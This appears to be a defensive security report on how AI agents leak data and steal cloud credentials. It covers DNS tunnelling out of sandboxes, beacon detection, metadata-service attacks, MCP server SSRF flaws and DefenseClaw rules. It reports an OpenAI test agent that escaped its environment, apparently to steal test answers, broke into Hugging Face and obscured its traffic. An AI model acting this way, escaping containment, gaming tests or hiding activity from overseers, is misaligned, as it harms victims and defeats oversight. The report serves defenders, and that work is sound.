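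This is a lab result that depends on product features Microsoft and xAI can change, but the wider risk applies to any assistant that fetches pages for anonymous visitors. A defender is more likely to notice the relay on the machine than on the network, because a program other than the user's browser is opening the assistant's site in a hidden window. Check Point advises defenders to look for automated or unusual use of AI sites, which many companies allow by default and seldom examine.

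### DNS lookups out of a code sandbox

Some companies run an agent's code in a sandbox with no internet access. This should prevent all of the arrangements above, but a sandbox that blocks web traffic may still allow domain name system (DNS) lookups, which an attacker can use as a slow two-way channel. When a program looks up a host name, the request passes from one DNS server to another until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, and an attacker can run that server for a domain they own. The host name can therefore carry data out, as it can in a web request, and the answer can carry an instruction back.

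The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found this gap in the Code Interpreter of Amazon's AgentCore, where agents run code for tasks such as data analysis. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had advertised the interpreter's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access." When the researchers ran a web request inside it, the request failed, but the domain name lookup that preceded it reached their server. They then built a working remote-control channel using only these lookups, and used it to run commands and read invented customer records from cloud storage.

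An attacker would need to get code running in the interpreter. BeyondTrust considers that realistic, because hostile instructions in an uploaded spreadsheet can influence the code an agent writes. The interpreter also includes more than 270 third-party packages, any of which an attacker might compromise. The damage depends on the interpreter's permissions. A default role in Amazon's starter kit allowed it to read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account, far more than data analysis requires.

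BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025, and AWS had reproduced it by September 4. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but withdrew it by the middle of that month. In December it decided to correct its description of the sandbox in the documentation instead, saying that the sandbox needs lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the channel on April 15. The case is a lab demonstration, and BeyondTrust's account mentions no real victims.

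Anyone who can see the sandbox's DNS lookups has a fair chance of spotting a channel that hides data in them. Each lookup carries little data, so the sandbox has to make many of them, with long and constantly changing names under one unfamiliar domain. DNS pattern rules match these features. The lookups would not appear in logs of web requests.

### The Hugging Face intrusion from the victim's side

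The largest real case had no human operator. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing for its ability to find and exploit software flaws broke into Hugging Face. According to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes Hugging Face's description, in which the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems.

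The agent first escaped from OpenAI's test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software the environment used. It then took over an outside code sandbox, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, identifies as running on the cloud company Modal. The agent had full administrator rights in the sandbox and used it as a base for the rest of the attack. Hugging Face therefore received hostile traffic from a third party's machine, with no visible link to OpenAI.

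The agent got in through the Hugging Face service that processes datasets uploaded by users. It configured a dataset so that the processing program returned its own local files, which included passwords and tokens. Later, it used a second flaw in the same program to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

That code had to receive commands from the sandbox outside and send results back. The Italian technology company noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists the channels. The main one was a request-capture service, on which the agent used more than a hundred single-use addresses. Paste sites and file-sharing hosts held further code. Public datasets on Hugging Face served as dead drops, places where one side leaves a message for the other to collect. When the network blocked direct outbound traffic, the agent went through an open proxy running on Hugging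 Face's own platform. The messages had a common format with sequence numbers and checksums, so they could travel by any of these routes. The agent didn't set up its own server, so a filter based on host reputation would have flagged little of this traffic.

Stolen credentials did more than new software flaws to widen the attack. The agent took cloud credentials from the metadata service. It also took a signing key from the secrets of one group of servers, which let it issue itself valid identity tokens. Late on July 11, it stole a credential that gave it administrator access to several server clusters, because a setup error had placed the account in an administrators' group. It also found a key to the company's private network, from which it could reach 181 enrolled devices. noze traces the escalation to these three ordinary configuration mistakes. An attacker working by hand could have exploited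 the same mistakes, though probably not as quickly. The agent carried out 44 percent of its recorded actions (7,677) on July 11.

The agent took much less than its access would have allowed. The only customer content it opened was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to the test and its solutions. It also read operational records of search queries. It had obtained permission to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software was intact. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The limited theft fits Hugging Face's view that the agent was after the answers. An intruder with other aims could have done far more with the same credentials.

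The two accounts of how Hugging Face noticed the attack differ in emphasis. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first statement, published on July 16, credits a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and finds connections between them. The later timeline, as summarized by noze, is more critical. Several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while it was under way. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were connected late. July 11 and 12 were a weekend, and the security team cut off the agent's network access on Monday, July 13. One of the repairs also suggests a delay, since a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

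The agent also hid much of the evidence by splitting up its messages, scrambling them with a key and compressing them. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators found the rest after reconstructing the key. They needed AI to get through the volume of material, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack commands. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

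Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. OpenAI learned what its agent had done only after Hugging Face had finished much of this work. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and asked it to revoke some credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

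### Detecting a beacon by its timing

A beacon's timing can be unusual even when its requests look harmless and go to a reputable host. Most beacons check in at a set interval, with some jitter, a random variation that attackers add so that the gaps aren't identical. People browsing the web don't follow a set interval. Defenders can measure the difference with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly regular requests and grows as the gaps become more uneven.

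For a beacon with a mean interval of T seconds and a jitter fraction j, each gap between check-ins falls between T(1 − j) and T(1 + j). If every value in this range is equally likely, the variance is the square of the range's width divided by 12. The width is 2jT, so the variance is j²T²/3 and the standard deviation is jT/√3. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, T, gives a coefficient of variation of j/√3.

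A beacon with a 60-second interval and 20 percent jitter therefore has gaps of 48 to 72 seconds, a standard deviation of about 7 seconds, and a coefficient of variation of about 0.12. The interval T cancels out, so an hourly beacon with the same jitter has the same coefficient. If the jitter only shortens the wait, the coefficient is about half as large. The table compares the beacon with other kinds of traffic, using invented but plausible examples.

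| Traffic to one host | Mean gap | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's scheduled job every 5 minutes, starting up to 6 seconds late | 300 s | 0.01 |
| Beacon with 20% jitter | 60 s | 0.12 |
| Beacon with 50% jitter | 60 s | 0.29 |
| Beacon with 100% jitter | 60 s | 0.58 |
| Requests at completely random moments | Any | 1 |
| Person who opens pages 2 seconds apart, with a 10-minute break after every tenth | 62 s | 2.9 |

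The coefficient separates the person from the beacons because browsing comes in bursts. Counting requests wouldn't, since the person and the beacons contact their hosts about equally often. Even the widest jitter in the table leaves a beacon more regular than requests sent at random moments. An attacker can hide a beacon better by tying its check-ins to the user's activity, which gives it some of the user's irregularity.

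The agent's scheduled job is a bigger problem for defenders because its requests are at least as regular as a beacon's. People ask agents to check a mailbox, a ticket queue or a server at fixed intervals, and a harness may also check for updates on a schedule. In the table, the legitimate job is more regular than any of the malicious examples, so a rule that ranked traffic by regularity would put it first. A defender needs a list of the scheduled jobs, with the program and destination for each, to find regular traffic that doesn't match any of them. SesameOp's operators could also change the waiting time whenever they liked, so they could easily evade a rule that looks for one particular interval.

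Interruptions can hide a beacon from this measure. If a laptop checks in exactly once a minute for eight hours and is then off for 16, the single long gap raises the coefficient from 0 to almost 15, far above that of the person in the table. Detectors can avoid this by using the median gap and the typical distance from it, which one long gap hardly affects. For the beacon with 20 percent jitter, the median stays at about 60 seconds and the typical distance at about 6.

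Short records cause the opposite error, because a few random requests can look regular by chance. If a rule raises an alert when the coefficient is below 0.2, five requests at random moments would trigger it about 1.3 percent of the time, and eleven would trigger it only about six times in a million. For a company whose logs contain 200,000 pairs of machine and host a day, that means about 2,500 false alarms with five requests per pair and about one with eleven. But an hourly beacon takes ten hours to check in eleven times, and a daily one takes ten days.

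A threshold of 0.2 catches practically every beacon with 20 percent jitter but misses most of those with 50 percent. Raising it to one third would catch most of the second group too, but would also produce about 120 false alarms a day from random traffic with eleven requests per pair. These rates are calculated for an idealised detector and leave out scheduled software, which probably causes most false alarms in practice. A longer record would not prevent those alarms, because it would only confirm that the software runs regularly. Measured rates would be more useful, but Microsoft gives none with its advice on finding SesameOp, and Help Net Security reports none for Darktrace's comparison with usual behaviour.

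Detecting beacons by timing also requires grouping the right requests together. The agent that attacked Hugging Face used more than a hundred single-use addresses on one capture service, so a detector that treated each address separately would have had too few requests to judge. Grouping by host solves that problem but can hide beacons on busy services. When malware and a legitimate agent on the same machine both use OpenAI's API, the agent's irregular requests fall between the malware's check-ins and obscure their rhythm. Microsoft therefore suggests listing which programs on each device connect to the API, and on how many days. A system utility that contacts a language model every day needs an explanation, while a code editor probably doesn't.

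## How agents reach cloud metadata services

A program on a rented cloud machine can send a request to the provider's metadata service at an address that the provider answers locally. The reply can contain credentials that usually work from anywhere. The request doesn't reach the firewall at the edge of the network, which has some chance of catching a beacon or webhook leak because that traffic crosses the internet. Laptops have no metadata service, so the risk concerns agents and MCP servers that run in the cloud. Whether an agent can make the request depends on its tools and on the protections that the machine's owner has switched on.

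### What the service is for

A cloud machine starts as a copy of a standard image, and a company may run hundreds of machines from the same image. Each machine has to find out its own name, region and start-up settings. Its programs also have to prove to other cloud services that they have permission to, for example, read a storage bucket (a named store for files). If developers put a permanent key in the image, anyone with a copy of the image would have the key. According to senyuuri's *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, cloud providers built the metadata service so that a machine could start up without secrets in its image.

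The owner of a cloud machine attaches a role, a set of permissions, to it. On AWS, a program requests the role's name from the metadata service and then its credentials. The reply contains a key identifier, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. The provider's programming libraries fetch the credentials automatically and renew them before they expire. The credentials usually last 1 to 12 hours, according to ldamoredev's *Cloud Instance Metadata Endpoints*, a set of security notes.

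AWS, Google and Microsoft's Azure all put the metadata service at 169.254.169.254. This address is in the *link-local* range, which routers don't forward, so only directly connected machines can reach it. Programs can use the same address on every machine without configuration, and nobody on the internet can send a request to it. The provider's software on the physical host receives each request and can identify which customer's machine sent it. The original design therefore has no password, and senyuuri describes being able to send the packet as the authorisation.

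That design identifies the machine but not the program, so a web server, a backup script and an AI agent on the same machine all get the same credentials if they request them. The owner's audit logs don't help much, because they record what someone does with the credentials but not the request that obtained them. An attacker who can repeat the request can also keep access with little effort. If the credentials last six hours, four requests a day are enough.

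### Capital One and what followed

The best-known theft of this kind happened at Capital One, an American bank, in 2019. The intruder found a web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website, that was configured to let outsiders send requests through it. SANS, a security training organisation, describes such an attack as tricking an application into querying the metadata service instead of fetching a legitimate resource. The metadata service's reply contained the credentials of the firewall's role, which could list and read the bank's storage buckets. InstaTunnel's *AWS Metadata Service Exploitation* (2025) reports the loss of over 100 million customer records and a fine of $80 million.

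The server-side request forgery (SSRF) gave the intruder credentials, but the breadth of the role's permissions determined how much they could take. A firewall has little need to read customer records. With a narrower role, the same flaw would probably have caused only a minor incident.

Attackers were still using the method two years later. In February 2021, an SSRF flaw in Adminer, a database administration program, became public, and someone published code that used it to obtain AWS credentials. According to Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, a group it calls UNC2903 used the flaw that June to get into victims' AWS environments.

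### What each provider requires of a request

Version 1 of the AWS service answers any plain GET request. The request needs no headers, according to Tenable's *Secure Your AWS EC2 Instance Metadata Service (IMDS)*, which cites AWS's documentation. A flaw that lets an outsider choose the address of a request is therefore enough to obtain the credentials.

AWS introduced version 2 in November 2019, a few months after Capital One disclosed its breach. It works in two steps:

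1. The program sends a request with the PUT method, including a header that states how long the session should last, up to six hours. The service returns a session token.
2. The program puts that token in a header of each later request for metadata or credentials.

An SSRF flaw usually lets the attacker control only the address of a request. The attacker can't turn a GET into a PUT or add a header, so both steps fail. Version 2 also refuses to issue a token if the request has the header that web proxies commonly add to forwarded traffic, which blocks attacks through some misconfigured proxies that pass on any method.

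Version 2 of the AWS metadata service protects a machine only if the owner makes it compulsory, because an attacker can otherwise use version 1. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* claimed in 2026 that most AWS machines still relied on version 1, but gave no count or source. Owners can check their own machines with one AWS query, which lists every machine in an account and shows whether version 2 is compulsory on each.

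AWS also lets the owner set a *hop limit* on the reply that contains the session token. Each device that forwards the reply lowers the limit by one and discards the reply if the limit reaches zero. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches the machine, but the machine can't forward it to a container (a walled-off environment for a program) on its internal network. Containers that share the machine's own network connection still receive it. The limit applies only to version 2's token reply, so it too is useless while version 1 is available. The default varies with how the owner launched the machine, so it is safer to set the limit explicitly.

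Google requires the header `Metadata-Flavor: Google`, and Azure requires `Metadata: true`. Both values are public and never change, so they show only that the sender could add a header, which an attacker with a basic SSRF flaw usually can't do. The second version of AWS's metadata service also requires the sender to change the request method, read the token in the reply and include it in the next request. A tool that can set headers but sends only GET requests would meet Google's and Azure's requirements but not AWS's.

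Containers often have their own sources of credentials. Amazon's container service gives each group of containers a separate role through another link-local address. The path includes an unpredictable identifier stored in an environment variable. An agent therefore needs to read environment variables as well as fetch URLs, but a plain GET request is then enough to get the credentials. Azure's hosting service for web apps uses a similar scheme with a secret header value. On Google's managed Kubernetes (a system for running many containers), a small server on each machine can give every group of containers its own identity. Kubernetes itself places a token for its control interface in a file inside each container by default, so a file-reading tool can expose that token without any network request.

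### Which agents can obtain the credentials

The table covers each combination of these protections and the four levels of network ability. Except in the last column, the agent is on a cloud machine with a role attached.

| Agent's network ability | AWS version 1 allowed | Google or Azure header | AWS version 2 required | Version 2 required, hop limit 1, agent in a container with its own network | Metadata address blocked for the agent | No role attached |
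|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches a URL | Yes | No | No | No | No | Nothing to obtain |
| Chooses method and headers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Nothing to obtain |
| Drives a browser | Yes | Only if it can run its own scripts | Only if it can run its own scripts | No | No | Nothing to obtain |
| Runs code or a shell | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless it gets out of the container | No, unless it can remove the block | Nothing to obtain |

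Header and token requirements distinguish the first row from the second and fourth. They block attacks through a fetch tool because the model can choose any address, but the harness always sends the same kind of request. An agent with a flexible request tool can meet them, because the provider's public documentation describes every required header. The agent can also complete version 2's token step by reading the token in one reply and copying it into the next call, as it would with any online service that requires a login.

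A browser opens an address by sending a GET request with its standard headers, so version 1 returns the credentials as a page of text. Scripts on an ordinary website can add a custom header to a request to another site only if that site permits it, and metadata services don't. An agent that can run its own scripts in the browser belongs in the second row.

With a shell, the agent can do whatever the provider's own libraries do, and its requests look the same as legitimate ones. Only blocking the address or giving the machine no useful role prevents this. The agent that broke into Hugging Face took credentials from the metadata service, but routine work can expose them too. ldamoredev describes a server that automatically tests proposed code changes. If it runs on a cloud machine with version 1 of the metadata service enabled, a stranger can propose a change with a test that prints the machine's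 credentials in a public log. A coding agent that runs tests from outside contributions faces the same problem, even if the model behaves perfectly.

The relevant row is the one for the tool that sends the request, and the credentials belong to the machine that tool runs on. For example, an agent on a laptop may use an MCP server in a company's cloud. If that server fetches any address it receives, a request for the metadata address reaches the server's metadata service.

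### MarkItDown and the same flaw elsewhere

Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server converts documents into Markdown, a simple text format that language models read easily. In January 2026, researchers at the security company BlueRock reported that the server accepted any address without checking where it led. When it ran on an AWS machine that allowed version 1 of the metadata service, they could give it the metadata address and receive the credentials of the machine's role as converted text. Bishop Fox, a security testing firm, reports in its post *Otto Support* that the tool would also read local files.

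Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that the scenario "does not create significant risk for our customers", since a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it wasn't designed for. That is fair if a person types the address, but it doesn't cover prompt injection, where a hostile document supplies the address without the user choosing it. Bishop Fox recommends accepting connections only from the same machine, because the server has no authentication. This blocks other machines, but an agent on the same machine can still connect, so hostile text that reaches the agent can still cause it to use the tool.

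Requiring version 2 of the metadata service would have stopped the demonstration, because the server only fetched addresses, but it would not have stopped the tool from reading files. securityhorror's security blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) argues that a document converter should have no cloud role at all, which is the simplest answer for a tool that doesn't need the cloud account.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argued in May 2026 that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem, and predicted that teams with no shared code would all introduce it. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang have since fixed such flaws after he reported them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). Google's flaw was in a server that connects agents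 to databases, and the advisory rates its severity at 8.0 out of 10.

JPMorgan's documentation-search server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. The bank introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's address. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, one of them for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings. Much of this rests on his own account, although Google's advisory confirms the part about Google. Because he was looking for this flaw, the five fixes show that unrelated teams make the mistake but not how often. None of the reports describes a theft of cloud credentials from these servers.

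A server's SSRF flaw can be outside the tools that the model sees, where a review of only the tool descriptions would miss it. In mcp-atlassian, a server for Atlassian's workplace software that has been downloaded more than 4 million times, the flaw was in the code that received incoming connections. Bishop Fox explains that the server took the address of the Atlassian service from a header in each request without checking it. By default, the server also accepted connections from other machines without a login, so anyone on the same network could redirect its traffic. Researchers combined this with a second flaw to take over a developer's computer, collecting AWS credentials and other keys on the way. Version 0.17.0 added a list of permitted domains.

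### How common the flaw is

The most quoted figure comes from BlueRock, which scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers in early 2026 and classed 36.7 percent, over 2,500, as "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF. securityhorror describes the sample as publicly exposed servers. Neither that post nor Petri's article gives BlueRock's criteria for that label or the number of results confirmed by hand.

*Stars Don't Save You*, a study by TrendAI, the name the security company Trend Micro uses for its AI work, found 4,982 security issues on 2,259 of 9,695 servers. That 23 percent covers SSRF, command injection, unauthorised file access and other flaws, yet it is well below BlueRock's figure for SSRF alone. The gap probably reflects differences in both tests and samples. Popularity and verification badges were poor guides to safety, and verified servers had nearly as many issues on average as unverified ones.

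In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 open-source repositories of MCP servers for flaws. Only 4.1 percent of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable. If the same proportion held for the roughly 2,570 servers that BlueRock counted as potentially vulnerable, about 105 would be exploitable. This figure only illustrates how many potentially vulnerable servers might not be exploitable. It isn't an estimate, because an unrestricted fetch is easier to recognise than many other flaws.

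| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock | Over 7,000 MCP servers | Servers potentially vulnerable to SSRF | 36.7% of servers |
| TrendAI | 9,695 MCP servers | Security issues of several kinds, including SSRF | 4,982 issues on 23% of servers |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Over 19,000 repositories | Share of AI-identified flaws of all kinds that were exploitable | 4.1% of flaws |

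None of these figures measures exposure of cloud credentials. An exploitable server exposes them only if it runs on a cloud machine with a role attached and the metadata service accepts the kind of request the server sends. A server on a developer's laptop does not meet the first condition, and many of the servers in these samples may never run in the cloud. The share that puts a cloud account at risk is therefore smaller than the headline figure, but nobody has published that share.

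Attackers look for such servers. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy AI service and captured the full instructions of a malicious agent in the summer of 2026. The agent searched the internet for exposed language models, gateways and MCP servers, mainly to run its own work on them at the victim's expense. It had about 74 tools, including some for stealing databases and harvesting credentials, and its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The decoy did not execute the tools, so the capture shows what the operators intended, not what they achieved. The article doesn't say whether any of the tools queried metadata services, but an operator who can already run commands on a cloud machine can do that with one shell request and no special tool.

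### Vertex AI and its service agents

Google's Vertex AI platform, where companies build and host agents, is an example of what can go wrong when a hostile person controls an agent's code. Google attaches a *service agent* to many of its cloud services. This is an account, managed by Google, that lets the service use the customer's resources. It is not an AI agent.

*Double Agent*, a report by the security company XM Cyber (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), described two ways for a person with few permissions to obtain a service agent's credentials. The first targeted Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs agents. Using the permission to update a deployed agent, Shparaga and Hasson hid remote-control code in a currency conversion tool. When someone called the tool, the code ran on the agent's machine and requested the service agent's token from the metadata service. The token gave access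 to the contents of the project's storage buckets and to its agents' stored conversations and memories.

The second way was simpler and used Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads computing work across a group of machines. A person with the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could open a link in Google's web console and get a shell with full administrator rights on the group's main machine. From there, one request to the metadata service returned a token that could read and write storage buckets, logs and databases, though its scope blocked changes to accounts and permissions.

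*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the same Agent Engine service agent. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that fetched the service agent's credentials whenever anyone called it. They could then read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download restricted software images belonging to Google. The token's scopes also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account lacked the separate permission needed to open anyone's data there. Google confirmed to the researchers that other controls prevented the service agent from altering Google's production images.

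Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team, which would decide whether to make a change. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, with only the permissions the AI agent needs. It has also modified the deployment process that Unit 42 used.

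Google's first position has some merit for Agent Engine, because anyone who may rewrite an agent's code can normally do whatever the agent can do, and customers should expect this when they grant that permission. The position is harder to accept for Ray, because few administrators would guess that a role called Viewer includes a shell with write access to the company's data. Google's required header stopped neither attack, since the researchers ran their own code and could add it. Neither team used prompt injection. Their results apply to malicious insiders, stolen accounts and ready-made agents that a company deploys without reading the code, but don't show how often an outsider could get a legitimate Vertex agent to make the metadata request.

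### Closing the route

If an agent doesn't use cloud services, its owner can run it on a machine with no AWS role, or no equivalent account on Google or Azure. The metadata service then has no credentials to return, whichever tool makes the request. It may still return the machine's start-up script, where developers sometimes leave passwords. On AWS, the owner can prevent this too by turning off the metadata service.

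An agent that needs cloud access should have a role that covers only its task. An agent that summarises reports might need to read only one bucket, for example, but the default role for Amazon's Code Interpreter allowed access to every bucket in the account. The owner can also attach conditions to a role so that its credentials work only from the company's own network. This stops a thief from using copied credentials elsewhere, but an agent with a shell can still use them from the machine it runs on.

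The next measure is to block the agent's path to the metadata address, which needs some care:

- AWS's *security groups*, the firewall settings that most customers use, don't filter traffic to the metadata service, although ldamoredev lists cloud security groups among the places to put the block. On AWS the rule has to go on the machine itself or in the software that manages its containers.
- Google's machines use the same address for domain name lookups. Blocking all traffic to it would break those, so the rule should cover only web requests.
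- An agent with administrator rights on the machine can delete a rule that the machine enforces. The agent should run in a container or under an account that can't change the firewall.
- A block on the whole link-local range also cuts off Amazon's separate credentials for containers, which may be the ones the agent is supposed to use.

ldamoredev ranks compulsory version 2 first among the remedies and says that it defeats the overwhelming majority of SSRF attacks on metadata services, without giving data. For ordinary web applications that ranking makes sense. For an agent that can run code, version 2 on its own does almost nothing, and the role and the block matter more. It is still worth requiring everywhere, because it costs little and protects the fetch tools and MCP servers on the same machines. AWS counts version 1 requests for each machine, so an owner can check that no old software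 depends on them before making the switch. A company-wide policy can then prevent individual teams from reversing it. A hop limit of 1 extends the protection to containers that have their own network, including those where an agent runs code.

Developers can check addresses inside the fetch tool itself. This is more reliable than text rules that look for the metadata address in a URL (covered in the next section), because those rules miss domain names that lead to it. Bishop Fox advises looking up the host name, comparing the resulting address with the private and reserved ranges, and repeating the comparison after every redirect. ldamoredev adds that the tool should connect to the exact address it has checked. Otherwise an attacker who controls the domain can return a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection, a trick called *DNS rebinding*. Google's fix for its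 database server included a guard against this.

Lists of blocked addresses are easy to get slightly wrong. The official MCP Registry, a directory of MCP servers, refused to connect to private addresses when it verified a publisher's domain. But GCVE's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, records that before version 1.7.7 the registry's list omitted several kinds of IPv6 address, so a request to a private address could still get through. A tool that needs only a few known sites is better off with a list of permitted ones.

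If all of this fails, the owner can still detect the use of stolen credentials. Tenable's *Exfiltrated, Signed, Delivered* notes that AWS has controls to detect and prevent the use of a machine's credentials from outside it. Such alerts produce few false alarms, because legitimate programs have no reason to copy a machine's temporary credentials to another computer. Someone has to see the alert quickly, since the credentials may be valid for 12 hours and copying a bucket may take minutes. The response should include cancelling the role's existing sessions, because fixing the original flaw doesn't invalidate credentials the attacker already has.

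The alert doesn't fire if the attacker works from the machine itself, as an agent with a shell can. In that case, the owner can watch for changes in the role's behavior, such as suddenly listing every bucket after months of reading only one. Datadog's *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service* also suggests looking for commands on the machine that query the metadata address directly. This works best if the owner records which program made each request, because the provider's libraries contact the address routinely, while a document converter or a script an agent has just written rarely has a reason to.

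## How outbound pattern rules are written and matched

A pattern rule pairs a description of text or an address with an action, such as raising an alert or refusing a request. The simplest pattern is a fixed name like `webhook.site`. Many rules use a *regular expression*, a notation that can describe a set of texts, such as "AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits", a common form of AWS key identifier. Software can check hundreds of these patterns in a fraction of a second, and the same input always gives the same result. But a rule finds only what its writer described in advance, and only where it runs.

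### Where a rule can run

A hostile web page might lead an agent to write and run a short program that posts a file to a capture service. The page's instructions appear in the prompt, the text that the harness sends to the model. The program appears in the model's output and in the arguments of the tool call that saves it. When the program runs, it looks up the capture service's host name and opens a connection. A rule for that host name could match at any of these points, but it would miss the command that starts the program if that command contains only a file name.

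| Place | What a rule can check there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's message and any web page or tool result the harness adds | Whether the model will act on the text |
| Model output | Everything the model writes | Requests the model didn't write, such as those from a skill's own code |
| Tool-call arguments | The address, headers and body that a tool is about to send | What a program does after it starts |
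| Command line | The command that started each program, whoever started it | Addresses inside the program's own files |
| DNS query | The host name a program looks up | The path and contents, and any connection to a numeric address |
| Network connection | The destination, time and amount of data, and usually the host name | The path and contents, unless a proxy decrypts them |

A rule on the prompt can stop an attack before the model responds, but it will also match a security article that quotes the same words. A match on a network connection shows that a program tried to contact the host, although the log may not record why. DNS rules do little to detect requests to the metadata service because programs usually contact it by its IP address. A network connection rule for the metadata service has to run on the cloud machine itself.

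### DefenseClaw and its c2 category

DefenseClaw is an open-source tool that checks what AI agents install, read, write and do. Cisco (2026) announced that it would be available from March 27, 2026. According to the project's description, Cisco's *DefenseClaw*, a plugin sends the name and arguments of each tool call to a local program, the gateway, before the tool runs. The gateway compares them with six categories of rules: secrets, dangerous commands, sensitive file paths, tampering with the agent's own instruction files, phrases typical of prompt injection, and "c2".

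In April 2026, Cisco listed 128 rules in DefenseClaw's default set, of which 18 were in the c2 category.

| What the rule looks for | Rules | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| webhook.site, Pipedream, RequestBin, HookBin | 4 | High | 0.90 |
| Burp Collaborator, interact.sh | 2 | High | 0.90 |
| oast.fun | 1 | High | 0.85 |
| ngrok | 1 | High | 0.85 |
| Canary Tokens | 1 | Medium | 0.75 |
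| Pastebin raw pages | 1 | Medium | 0.70 |
| Metadata services of AWS, Google and Azure | 3 | Critical | 0.95 |
| AWS metadata address in hexadecimal | 1 | Critical | 0.95 |
| AWS metadata address in decimal or octal | 2 | Critical | 0.93 |
| DNS TXT lookup with a random-looking name | 1 | High | 0.78 |
| `nslookup` command with a hexadecimal subdomain | 1 | High | 0.80 |

The first eight rules cover services that receive data from outside. Pipedream is a workflow service that gives users addresses to post data to, and ngrok provides tunnels. Security testers use Burp Collaborator, interact.sh and oast.fun to prove that a hidden flaw exists, by making the tested system contact a server they can watch. Canary Tokens are decoys, such as a link in a fake document that alerts its owner when someone opens it. An agent that contacts one may have triggered a decoy set by its own company's security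 team, which is useful to know but isn't data theft.

The two DNS rules match signs of data hidden in lookups. TXT records hold free text, so they are a convenient way to return instructions. The second rule would match in a tool call because `nslookup` is a command that a person or agent types, but it wouldn't cover a program that makes the same lookup through the operating system.

Cisco's list gives no basis for its confidence values, so 0.90 shouldn't be read as a measured rate of 90 correct matches in 100. The values are more useful as a ranking. That ranking is plausible because programmers have more everyday reasons to read a Pastebin page than to query a metadata address written in octal.

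None of the 18 titles refers to timing, and Cisco notes that no stage of the inspection uses the clock to make a decision. The category therefore catches a beacon only if it contacts one of the suspicious destinations the rules cover. A beacon that checked in with webhook.site would match on its first request. One that contacted an attacker's newly registered domain every minute for a month would match none of the destination rules, and neither would SesameOp's traffic to OpenAI. The category does cover capture services and paste sites, both of which the agent in the Hugging Face intrusion used.

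Slack and Discord webhook URLs are in the secrets category, with high severity and 0.95 confidence. This makes sense because anyone with such a URL can post to the channel. But the rule's title covers any Slack webhook URL, so a match doesn't show whether the channel belongs to the company or to an attacker.

The rules may have changed since April. In July 2026, ClawHub's *DefenseClaw Security*, the plugin's page in the public registry for OpenClaw add-ons, still described six categories, including C2 patterns, but did not list individual rules. According to Cisco's *Release*, the rule set has its own version number and is updated in minor "patch" releases. Owners should therefore read the rule files in their own installation rather than rely on a published list. A stricter profile may not have more rules. Cisco describes the strict set as adding some, but counts 128 in each of the three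 profiles, including 18 in the c2 category.

### A request to webhook.site

Cisco's *Block webhook.site exfil* is a recipe for adding a firewall rule, a text rule and an alert to DefenseClaw. In its example, an agent receives an instruction to post the user's private SSH key to an address on webhook.site.

1. The gateway checks the prompt. A rule flags the instruction at high severity, and if DefenseClaw is in *action mode*, in which it can block as well as log, the gateway refuses the request and records the event.
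2. Slack receives a notification.
3. If the agent makes the request anyway, perhaps through a second agent that it started, the firewall rule refuses the connection.

The text rule checks the model's output for web addresses that contain the names of webhook.site, RequestBin or ngrok. The built-in c2 rule adds a check on the tool call's arguments.

The firewall rule covers more services than the text rule. It lists seven domains, adding Pipedream, HookBin and Postman Echo, a service that returns whatever a program sends it. The recipe's introduction also mentions paste sites and Slack and Discord webhooks, but neither new rule covers them.

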